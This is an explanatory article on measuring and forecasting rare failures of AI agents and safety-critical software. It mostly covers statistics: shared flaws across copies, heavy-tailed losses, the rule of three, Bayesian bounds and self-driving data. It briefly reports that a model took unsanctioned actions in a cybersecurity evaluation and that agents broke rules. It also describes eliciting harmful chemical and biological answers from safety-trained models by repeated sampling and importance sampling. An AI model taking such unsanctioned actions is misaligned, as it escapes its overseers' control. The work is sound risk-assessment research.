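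Such a mixture also changes how often long tasks succeed. If every step had a 0.5% risk of failure, fewer than 1% of 1,000-step tasks would succeed. In the mixture, about 45% succeed, and nearly all of those are easy tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a similar pattern. It treats the idea that risk compounds independently from step to step as a useful baseline rather than a confirmed law, and concludes that long runs tend to go either well or catastrophically wrong, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which.

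Zhao gave two open models the same problems at two lengths and compared their accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on those first steps. The largest part of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists that the models had to read. The problems were artificial, but the results show that an error rate measured on a ten-step task may be too low for the first ten steps of a longer one.

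### One flaw in many copies

A company can run 1,000 copies of an agent as easily as one, and all of them use the same model. Suppose each copy fails on one day in 10,000. If the copies fail independently, the company should expect an average of 0.1 failures a day and will rarely see two or more on the same day. If the copies instead share a flaw that some event triggers on one day in 10,000, the average is still 0.1 failures a day, but all 1,000 copies fail on the same day.

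| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Days with at least one failure | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| Typical number on a bad day | 1 | 1,000 |
| Chance of no failure in ten years | Practically zero | 69% |

In the second pattern, which engineers call common-cause failure, one flaw or event makes several components or copies fail together. The table shows why this pattern is easy to miss. The company with independent failures sees one about every ten days, and its staff learn how to deal with them. The company with the shared flaw will probably see no failures for ten years. When the flaw does cause failures, staff must reverse 1,000 wrong payments at once, and the company's reserves must cover them all.

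The expected number of failures is np whether or not the failures are independent, because averages add up either way. The chance of at least one failure is therefore never more than np. Dependence changes how the failures are spread over time. For the same average, copies that tend to fail together have fewer bad days but many more failures on each, and np does not limit how many can happen together.

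Real copies usually fall somewhere between these extremes. A trigger might be a software update, a change in a common invoice format or an instruction that fraudsters have found to work. It may not affect every copy, because random sampling can lead two copies to respond differently to the same input. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation in which the same model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. If a trigger made each of 1,000 copies fail with that probability, about 209 would fail on the same day. Using different models reduces the overlap, but different models can still make the same errors.

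### When a few failures cause most of the harm

So far every failure has counted the same. The expected harm from n actions is n × p × s, where s is the average loss per failure, but an average is a poor guide to the worst case. The worst case depends on the tail of the loss distribution, meaning how quickly the probability falls as losses get larger.

Two distributions can both average $100 per failure but differ greatly in how often they produce large losses. In an exponential distribution, the probability of exceeding a given loss falls by the same proportion with each additional dollar. A loss above $1,000 has a chance of about 1 in 22,000, and one above $10,000 will in practice never happen. In a Pareto distribution, that probability falls by the same proportion each time the loss doubles. In a typical example, with a tail exponent of 1.5, about one failure in 160 costs more than $1,000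 and one in 5,200 costs more than $10,000. Statisticians call a tail heavy if it shrinks more slowly than an exponential one, and light otherwise.

The difference grows with use. If an operator records 10,000 times as many failures, the largest exponential loss typically rises by about $920, while the largest Pareto loss becomes more than 460 times as large. As its business grows, an operator with heavy-tailed losses should therefore expect failures far worse than any it has seen.

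Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke (2026), in *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk*, looked for this pattern in 25,400 coding-agent sessions at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The costliest 10% of sessions accounted for 57% of the estimated cost of the agents' mistakes, and the costliest 1% accounted for 20%. If session costs followed an exponential distribution, those shares would be about 33% and 6%. The exponential fit much worse than the two best candidates, a Pareto distribution and a "cutoff" Pareto, which has a light tail because very large losses become rare faster than in an ordinary Pareto.

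The two versions give very different predictions for larger numbers of sessions. With 10,000 times as many, or about 254 million, the costliest session would typically cost around $10,000 under the cutoff version and around $760,000 under the ordinary one. The observed sessions can't show which is right, because the versions disagree about events far rarer than any in the sample. The costs are also estimates, so an error in pricing a few large mistakes could change the fitted tail. And coding sessions may be a poor guide to agents that handle money or medicines, whose mistakes differ in kind and size.

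Knowledge of the setting can sometimes show that losses have a maximum when the data can't. A commenter on the forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* points out that an insurer can't pay out more than the total value of the buildings it covers. Similarly, if the payment software refuses any transfer above, say, $50,000, the invoice agent can't lose more than that on a single payment. But if 1,000 copies share a flaw and each sends one wrong payment of $50,000 on the same day, the company loses $50 million.

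### Do more capable agents behave more consistently?

Better models might solve much of this problem by failing less often and less erratically. Rabanser and colleagues tested that idea on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 26 customer-service tasks and 165 questions from GAIA, a test that requires browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. Each model attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail at random 20% of the time. They calculated twelve metrics in four groups from the results.

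| Group | What the metrics cover | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same kinds of action, same order of actions, similar use of resources | Little improvement, and smaller models often did as well or better |
| Robustness | Accuracy when tools fail, formats change or instructions are reworded | Near the maximum for faults and formats, but very uneven for rewording |
| Predictability | Calibration, ability to tell successes from failures, mean squared error of confidence | Calibration improved, but telling successes from failures did not improve on GAIA |
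| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how badly | The most capable models from each provider broke rules least often |

Overall reliability, which combines the first three groups, rose only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't, but again reliability improved less than accuracy. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

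Consistency scores have stayed flat partly because the metric scores steady failure as high as steady success. If a new model succeeds on about half of its attempts at a task that its predecessor always failed, the score falls from 1 to nearly zero even though the new model is more useful. This may explain some of the advantage of smaller models, although Rabanser and colleagues suggest another cause: larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs. For an operator, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds every time is easier to interpret than the consistency score.

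That share can be much lower than a single success would suggest. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that one strong agent, given ten attempts at each task, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% on every attempt. It never solved about 22% of them and had mixed results on the other 42%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, a 78% chance of at least one success in ten attempts would mean a success rate of only about 14% per attempt, and ten successes in a row would almost never occur. The agent's failures therefore depended heavily on the task, but on many tasks also on chance.

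How much an agent's results vary also depends on the model. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated the same 50 tasks with several models and found that results changed between runs on 18% of the tasks for the steadiest model and 46% for the least steady. Results seem to vary more when agents work for longer. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that the errors of reasoning models from the summer of 2025 became less consistent the longer the models thought and acted.

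Good results in tests where tools work reliably may also overstate how consistently an agent will succeed in use. *Claw-Eval* (2026) made up to 60% of tool calls fail or respond slowly. The models' chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts barely changed, but their chance of succeeding all three times dropped sharply. Rabanser and colleagues had found agents robust to tool failures, but they introduced failures less often and measured average accuracy, which can hide a loss of consistency.

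*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested newer models on ordinary tasks and on versions with added hazards. The hazards cut the success rate of the five best models from 92.9% to 46.3%, nearly twice the drop for the five weakest, which started from lower success rates. Every model that made four attempts lost more from tasks it could no longer solve at all than from tasks it now solved inconsistently. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on the ordinary tasks but first on the hazardous ones, so an operator who chose a model by its score on ordinary tasks could easily choose the wrong one.

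In response to the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway, Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Their evidence is limited because it comes from two benchmarks, with one software framework for each, and relies on another language model to judge safety. Still, newer models break rules less often, which is encouraging for high-stakes actions, where breaking a rule matters more than taking steps in an unusual order.

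### Can falling failure rates outpace growing use?

As people use agents more, the expected number of serious failures, np, falls only if the probability of failure per use, p, shrinks by a larger factor than the number of uses, n, grows. If use triples in a year, p has to fall to less than a third of its starting value. Expected harm falls only if n × p × s falls, where s is the average loss per failure.

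Past progress makes this plausible for ordinary errors. Kwa and colleagues found that the length of software tasks that agents complete 80% of the time doubled about every 204 days (roughly seven months). If the chance of failure per minute of work is constant within a task, it is inversely proportional to that length, so it halved over the same period. Use has been growing at a similar pace. According to Anthropic's study of how people use its coding tool, Claude Code, the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity more than doubled after late 2025, and the value of a typical task rose by about 25% over seven months. If the loss from a failure rises with the value of the task, the failure probability would have to fall by a factor of more than 2.5 to keep expected harm constant. This comparison is rough, since a share of projects is not a count of actions and the task-length trend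 dates from early 2025, but it suggests that expected harm could rise or fall.

The condition also has to hold for serious failures specifically. Suppose a new version of the invoice agent makes 20 errors per million payments instead of 100, but only minor errors have become rarer, and five payments per million still lose a large sum. If the company doubles its payments from one million to two million a year, total errors fall from 100 to 40 while serious losses rise from five to ten. Scheurer and colleagues think something similar may be happening with AI agents in general. Developers report that their models misbehave less often, but evaluation and training mostly target common failures that do little harm, and the most serious incidents so far happened in 2026.

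If a failure must never happen even once, lowering the expected number each year may not be enough, because the chances accumulate. Suppose the expected number of such failures is 0.1 in the first year. If that number stays the same, the chance of at least one failure within 50 years is 99.3%. If it halves every year, the expected total over all time is only 0.2, and the chance that the failure ever happens is 18%. But if it falls more slowly, as 0.1 divided by the number of the year (0.05 in the second year, 0.01 in the tenth), the total grows without bound, and the failure is certain to happen eventually.

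## How much can testing show about a very small failure probability?

An operator who wants to know whether a failure probability is low enough, or falling fast enough, has to watch the system work. The simplest evidence is a run of trials with no serious failure. Such a run limits how high the failure probability p can plausibly be, but it can't show that p is zero.

As before, n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When all n have succeeded, any value of p that gave this result less than a 5% chance is hard to believe. The 95% upper bound is therefore the value that solves

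(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms, with ln(1 − p) ≈ −p as before, gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure probability is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about 0.3%. At 99% confidence, the bound rises to about 4.6/n. Observed failures also raise the bound. At 95% confidence, it is about 4.7/n with one failure and 6.3/n with two.

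*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence means a system with a failure probability above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. It doesn't mean that p has a 95% probability of being below the bound.

A system whose failure probability is exactly at the bound would also pass only 5% of the time. The invoice agent, which loses a large sum on five payments in a million, would need about 600,000 payments without a serious loss to support a bound of 5 × 10⁻⁶, but it would average three serious losses over that many payments. To have a 90% chance of passing, an agent would need a failure probability nearly 30 times lower than the bound.

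### Reviewing the first 500 prescriptions

Suppose a health service lets an AI issue prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

Even if all 500 decisions are flawless, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6%. At that rate, a service with 100,000 patients would make 600 serious errors. The review would very probably expose a common problem, but it would probably miss a rare one:

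| True failure probability | Chance that 500 decisions include no failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 200 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% |

A bound of 10⁻⁵ would require about 300,000 clean decisions. If the weekly sample contained 50 prescriptions, the physicians would need 115 years to check that many.

The 0.6% bound also holds only if the physicians notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 1.2%. Restricting the AI to a short list of low-risk treatments would limit the harm of a wrong prescription, regardless of how many decisions physicians have reviewed.

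### Testing for one failure in a billion

Aviation engineers faced a more extreme form of the same problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that is allowed a failure probability of only 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before it fails. They calculated how long a test would take, on average, to produce one failure.

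| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁰ hours (1.14 million years) |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate, so a proper test would take even longer. Butler and Finelli added that the cost of fault-tolerant computers rarely allowed more than ten copies. Copies of an AI agent are much cheaper, and a million of them would run for a total of 10¹⁰ hours in about 14 months. But each copy would need realistic inputs, and someone would have to judge its outputs.

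They did find an exception for systems that act rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes R seconds and the system receives m inputs during a mission, the expected time to find a failure is

R × m / (allowed failure probability per mission).

If each test takes 0.1 seconds and the target is still 10⁻⁹, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing. A system that receives one input an hour needs 31.7 years, and one that receives one a month needs 16 days. Butler and Finelli thought a lower input rate would rarely help in practice, because a flight-control system can't reduce its input rate, systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one, and checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

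The invoice agent fits the exception fairly well. If each test takes ten seconds, 100 copies could process 300,000 invoices in under nine hours. Checking the results would take much longer. A clerk who spent two minutes on each invoice would need 10,000 hours, or more than five working years. The test invoices must also resemble those the agent will receive in future, including the unusual ones.

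Extrapolating from past improvement can still require many years of testing. In a reliability growth model, engineers record how often a program fails as they remove each bug, fit a curve, and predict the failure rate after the latest fix. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of bug removal. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. Even for a system with one input a minute, tested at 1,000 times its normal speed, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 19 and 66 years, depending on the program.

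### Do probabilities make sense for software faults?

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They examined four kinds of evidence: reliability growth, testing of a finished system, calculations based on redundancy, and good engineering practice. Each was limited in how strict a target it could support. Combining them supported stronger claims, but these were still often several orders of magnitude weaker than real applications required. Researchers call a target ultra-high reliability when no feasible amount of failure-free testing could, by itself, give enough confidence that a system meets it.

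In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini maintained this conclusion, but faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the number of tests was less of an obstacle. Doubts about the test itself mattered more, such as whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that marked the answers was correct. Self-driving cars illustrate the change of scale. By 2020 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million on roads, according to Zhao and colleagues. The value of the simulated miles as evidence depends on how accurate the simulator is.

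Butler and Finelli argue that software can have a failure probability because its inputs arrive at random, so its failures do too. Some engineers reject such probabilities altogether, because hardware wears out at random but a design fault is either present or absent, and an ordinary program will give the same wrong answer each time it receives the same input. Butler and Finelli accept that software is in this sense simply correct or incorrect. But in the earlier formula for the failure probability, p = Σ P(x) q(x), the shares P(x) can put p strictly between 0 and 1 even when every q(x) is 0 or 1.

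Another objection is practical. Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect consider it infeasible to estimate probabilities for design faults, and think that demanding such estimates wastes resources and encourages self-delusion. These critics want better development practices without the estimates. Others cited Littlewood and Strigini's own argument to defend existing certification rules, arguing that since nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, regulators were right to approve aircraft software without such a demonstration.

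Littlewood and Strigini answer that these two groups disagree about which practices lead to fewer accidents, and that nobody can settle this without reasoning about probabilities. They consider it a useful result if the calculation shows little ground for confidence before a system enters service. They also deny having set a universal limit, although other writers often credit them with one of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. How low a failure probability an assessor can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Their reply is persuasive for the invoice agent, whose operator can count invoices and losses. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant, because nobody knows the shares P(x).

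### Conservative Bayesian inference

Unlike the rule of three, Bayesian inference takes into account what engineers know before a test begins. An assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p, and updates it with the test results. But when a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which assessors can seldom fully justify.

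Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) starts from a claim, held with confidence θ, that the failure probability p is no higher than ε, the developers' engineering goal. It also assumes a tiny minimum for p, because tyres and engines can fail even if the software is perfect. Infinitely many priors fit these two assumptions. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence, after the test, that p is below a required bound b.

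The proof has three steps:

1. For any prior that fits the claim, there is another with all its weight on just three values of p that gives the same final confidence. One value is at or below ε, one is between ε and b, and one is above b.
2. Moving the weight from the middle value to the one above b always lowers the final confidence, so the worst prior has only two values.
3. When the test is free of failures, the worst position for the good value is ε, where a clean run is least likely. The worst position for the bad value is just above b, where a clean run is most likely.

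After n clean trials, the assessor can therefore be sure of a confidence of at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

To reach confidence c, the number of clean trials must be about

n = ln[ c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ] / (b − ε).

Zhao and colleagues applied this to a calculation by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation. US drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet of self-driving cars would need about 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe. If an assessor is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, then θ is 0.9, b is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and ε is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. The logarithm is about 0.75, so the fleet needs 69 million miles without a fatality.

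The required mileage is lower almost entirely because of the prior claim. The assessor starts 90% confident that the cars meet a far stricter standard than the one in question, and the 69 million miles raise confidence in the easier standard from 90% to 95%. With a prior confidence of 10%, the requirement rises to 476 million miles, more than under the rule of three. The two methods require the same mileage when the prior confidence is about 50%.

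Zhao and colleagues suggest that a separate safety system could justify strong prior confidence if it can bring the car to a safe stop and is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. They acknowledge that how to justify enough confidence for the safety levels now wanted is still unsolved. This kind of prior also can't support a bound below ε, however long the test.

In a later paper, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) measured how much an unexamined prior can contribute to the apparent evidence. The uniform prior, a common choice, treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. With it, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough for 99% confidence that the next 46 will also succeed. Salako and Muhammad kept only what the uniform prior implies about three broad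 ranges of failure probability, and assumed the least favourable shape within each range. The requirement rose to between 39,000 and 47,000 demands, which shows that most of the apparent evidence had come from the shape of the prior.

### Correlated tests and incomplete records

Both approaches so far assume that trials are independent. But a run of test invoices may come from the same few suppliers, or a marking program may miss the same type of error every time. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2024) added a second unknown, the probability that a trial fails if the one before it failed. If this is higher than p, failures cluster, and so do successes.

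With even a little doubt that test results are independent, passing more tests can eventually reduce confidence in a system. A good system that fails on average once in 100,000 demands has only a 37% chance of passing 100,000 tests in a row. A bad system whose results are perfectly correlated will pass every test if it passes the first. As the run of passes grows longer, it becomes better evidence for the bad system, or for a faulty test, than for the good system.

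Even slight doubt about whether the tests are independent can weaken the bound greatly. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 tests without a failure support 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, if the assessor is certain that the tests are independent. If the assessor instead assigns a 0.35% probability to the tests being positively correlated, the bound is 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. This is because the long run without failures raises that 0.35% to about 1%, which is all the doubt that a claim at 99% confidence allows.

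This is a worst case, and additional evidence can rule it out. An assessor might insert known errors to check that the test detects them, or show that the test cases are as varied as real ones. A few observed failures can also help, because perfectly correlated results would be all successes or all failures, but the assessor then needs many more tests without failures to make up for them.

If the software might be free of faults, further tests without a failure never reduce confidence, but correlation still limits how high it can rise. With a 70% prior probability that the software is fault-free and a 1% probability of positive correlation, confidence can't exceed about 98.6%. Salako and Zhao allow for fault-free software in simple reactor-protection systems, but not in self-driving cars, which rely on machine learning for a complex task.

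Incomplete records can make a claim too optimistic. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that can fail either by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Whether the log distinguishes the two types makes no difference until a failure occurs, but it can then matter greatly. In the paper's example, an assessor who knows that a failure occurred but not which type may need only about a thousandth as many failure-free decisions to regain the lost confidence as one who knows the type.

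If the assessor believes that a good monitor might almost never intervene needlessly, a single needless intervention is strong evidence that this monitor is not a good one. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor has practically no failures of that type, no number of later successes will restore confidence. A record that doesn't separate failures by type hides this possibility, so an invoice operator should log whether each loss came from a wrong account, a wrong amount or a duplicate payment, as well as the total.

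### What the self-driving record can resolve

Self-driving taxis are the best-documented case of a machine-learning system that repeats a dangerous task many millions of times. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026 (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). The company calculates that they were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo's cars, against about 1,026 for human drivers.

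An independent study covers a smaller distance, roughly 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the study's crash rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Over that distance, those rates imply about 64 crashes instead of 203.

| Severity | Crashes or deaths at human rates | Recorded | What the record can show |
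|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes in the independent study | about 203 | about 64 | A reduction of 60% to 76%, allowing for chance |
| Crashes with injuries | about 1,026 | about 185 | A reduction of 79% to 84%, allowing for chance |
| Deaths | about 3 | – | Even with none, not quite enough to show parity with human drivers |

The ranges assume that crashes are independent and that the human rates are exact. There are enough crashes and injuries that chance can't explain the difference in those rates. The main uncertainty is whether the comparison is fair, for example whether the human drivers faced the same roads and traffic. An average can also hide differences between places. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports Austin as an exception to the favourable result.

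The fleet's 271 million miles are too few to show that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. At the 2013 human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected over that distance. Even with no deaths, the 95% upper bound on the fleet's rate would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. With one death, the bound would be 1.75. To show that fatal crashes are five times rarer than for human drivers, the fleet would need to drive almost 1.4 billion miles without one.

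Serious crashes fall between these cases. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer of them than human drivers, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). The precision of that figure depends on the number of crashes it is based on. For instance, if human drivers would have had 60 serious crashes, a 95% reduction would mean Waymo's cars had three, and because of chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

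The large fall in injuries makes it reasonable to expect fewer deaths too, but this means inferring the rate of rarer failures from that of common ones. A fault that causes only fatal crashes would hardly affect the injury figures. The cars also share software, so a flaw that no event has yet triggered could affect many of them at once.

### Why each update weakens earlier evidence

All these bounds apply to one version of a system, but developers change their systems constantly. A new version of a language model can behave differently on any input, so q(x) may rise for some inputs even if the average improves. After a serious failure, the developer will normally change the system, and the earlier record then describes a version no longer in use.

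Earlier evidence keeps some value if there is good reason to think that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much for a self-driving car whose old version had driven 69 million miles without a fatality, just enough for the claim of parity with human drivers. To make the same claim for the new version, the developer needs the following additional miles without a fatality:

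| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Additional miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the assessor had strong prior confidence in the old version's design and has only a weaker claim about the new one. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city and the assessor is 99% or 80% confident that the roads there are no more dangerous.

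A history of successful updates doesn't remove the doubt about the latest one. Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's test data, which included 528 takeovers by a human driver. After correction, the models were useful for forecasting how often takeovers would happen. But the latest update might have broken the trend, or even raised the failure rate sharply, and the models wouldn't show this until the next failure.

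Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright that found a more conservative rule than discarding the old record after a fix and counting again from zero. The rule keeps both the failure and the earlier successes in the count, and assumes that the fix changed nothing. Under the uniform prior, it raises the 4,602 clean demands in the earlier example to a total of 9,229 demands, including the one that failed.

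Frequent updates leave little time to test each version in use. Suppose the invoice agent's million payments are spread evenly over three years, and its operator adopts a new model every three months. Each version then handles about 83,000 payments. Even if none of them goes seriously wrong, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ on the version's failure probability, seven times the agent's actual one. To justify a smaller bound, the operator must keep each version longer, rerun a large set of past invoices on every new version, or find a reason besides the new version's payment record to believe it is no worse than the old one.

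## Can rare failures be forecast from small tests?

Suppose the invoice agent handles 1,000 test invoices without a serious failure. The rule of three uses only the numbers of passes and failures, so it gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate whether the agent never came close to paying a wrong account or came close fifty times. An evaluator who can also measure how close each test came to failure may be able to predict serious failures before any occur.

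### Measuring near misses

A language model can answer the same query well a thousand times and badly the next. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that one output sampled for it shows a specified bad behaviour. It corresponds to q(x) in the earlier formula for the failure probability.

An evaluator can estimate this probability by running the query many times and counting the bad outputs, but at a probability of 10⁻⁴ that takes about 10,000 runs for each bad output. If the bad output is one known piece of text, such as a supplier's old account number, the evaluator can use much less computation by calculating the chance of that exact output from the model's own probabilities, without sampling. This works even if the chance is 10⁻²⁰, but it leaves out all other bad outputs. If the model reasons at length before answering, its answer depends on the reasoning, so the evaluator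 still has to sample.

The method of extrapolating from these probabilities comes from Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. From tests on 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast three quantities for a much larger number of queries, n:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
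- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers each query once. This is the repeated-use formula with a different failure probability for each query.

### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

The forecast of worst-query risk takes five steps:

1. The evaluator estimates the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Each probability becomes a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. With natural logarithms, a probability of 10⁻⁶ scores −2.63, 10⁻⁴ scores −2.22 and 50% scores 0.37.
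3. For each of the ten highest scores, the evaluator estimates S(ψ), the share of all queries that would score higher. About one query in 1,000 should beat the top score in a test of 1,000.
4. The evaluator fits a straight line to those ten points, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where the slope a is negative.
5. The score that one query in n exceeds is the point on the line where S(ψ) = 1/n, which is ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Converting this score back into a probability gives the forecast.

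The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the line becomes nearly straight at high scores. They justify this choice partly by analogy with how language models improve during training, and otherwise by how well the forecasts perform.

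A straight line means that each tenfold increase in n shrinks the size of the probability's exponent by the same factor. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent's size has fallen from 6 to 4, so each further tenfold increase in n should multiply it by two thirds.

| Number of queries | Typical highest elicitation probability | Basis |
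|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

An evaluator who ran each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly have seen no failure. But the forecast is sensitive to the data. If the second test figure had been 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 0.03%, about 50 times lower. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

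### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. For each topic, a language model wrote 100,000 queries, and they measured how likely two Claude models and their base versions were to respond with a fixed sentence containing a key fact. They compared the forecasts with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

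86% of the misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the test sizes tried, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so these forecasts erred on the side of caution.

The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for the baseline. Most forecasts were useful, but if 72% of them missed by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, which is a factor of thousands.

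The method did better on behaviour frequency, where its forecasts were off by a factor of about six on average. It also worked in a smaller but more realistic test. The researchers sampled at least 100 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any reply that contained a telltale keyword. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later query did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

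Looking only at the worst query can understate the aggregate risk. In the results, the chance of at least one harmful output could be high even when no query had a high elicitation probability, because many small probabilities added up.

### Importance sampling

Repeated sampling is wasteful when nearly every output is harmless. If a bad output has a probability of 10⁻⁴, 500 plain samples contain 0.05 of them on average, and about 95% of such tests contain none. Importance sampling draws outputs from a different source, the proposal, which produces bad outputs more often. It then corrects for the difference by weighting each one:

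estimate = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × P_model(xᵢ) / P_proposal(xᵢ).

Here x₁ to xₖ are the k samples from the proposal, and h is 1 for a bad output and 0 otherwise. The weight is the ratio of the two probabilities.

Suppose the proposal produces bad outputs 10% of the time. In the simplest case, it makes every bad output exactly 1,000 times as likely as the model does, so each has a weight of 10⁻³. Then 500 samples contain about 50 bad outputs, and the estimate is about 50 × 10⁻³ / 500 = 10⁻⁴, which matches the model's true rate. The estimate's typical error is about 13%. Plain sampling would need roughly 550,000 samples to be as precise.

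The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, provided the proposal can produce every bad output that the model can. But a single estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose half of the model's bad outputs are of a second type, which the proposal produces only once in 100,000 samples. In 99.5% of tests, the 500 samples contain none of these, so the estimate is about half the true value, and a tester cannot tell from the samples that it is too low. In the other 0.5%, one such output appears with a weight of 5 and raises the estimate to about 100 times the true value.

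Combining several proposals can reduce this danger. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) did this to estimate how often a small model that writes children's stories would write something very hard to read. They drew stories at several strengths of bias towards unusual text, weighted them all together, and calculated confidence intervals by resampling the results.

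### What 10,000 answers to the same question reveal

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to harmful answers. They first used plain sampling to estimate how common such answers were. They put 313 harmful requests to five open models with safety training, without trying to disguise the requests or trick the models. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful.

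| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one, 10,000 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
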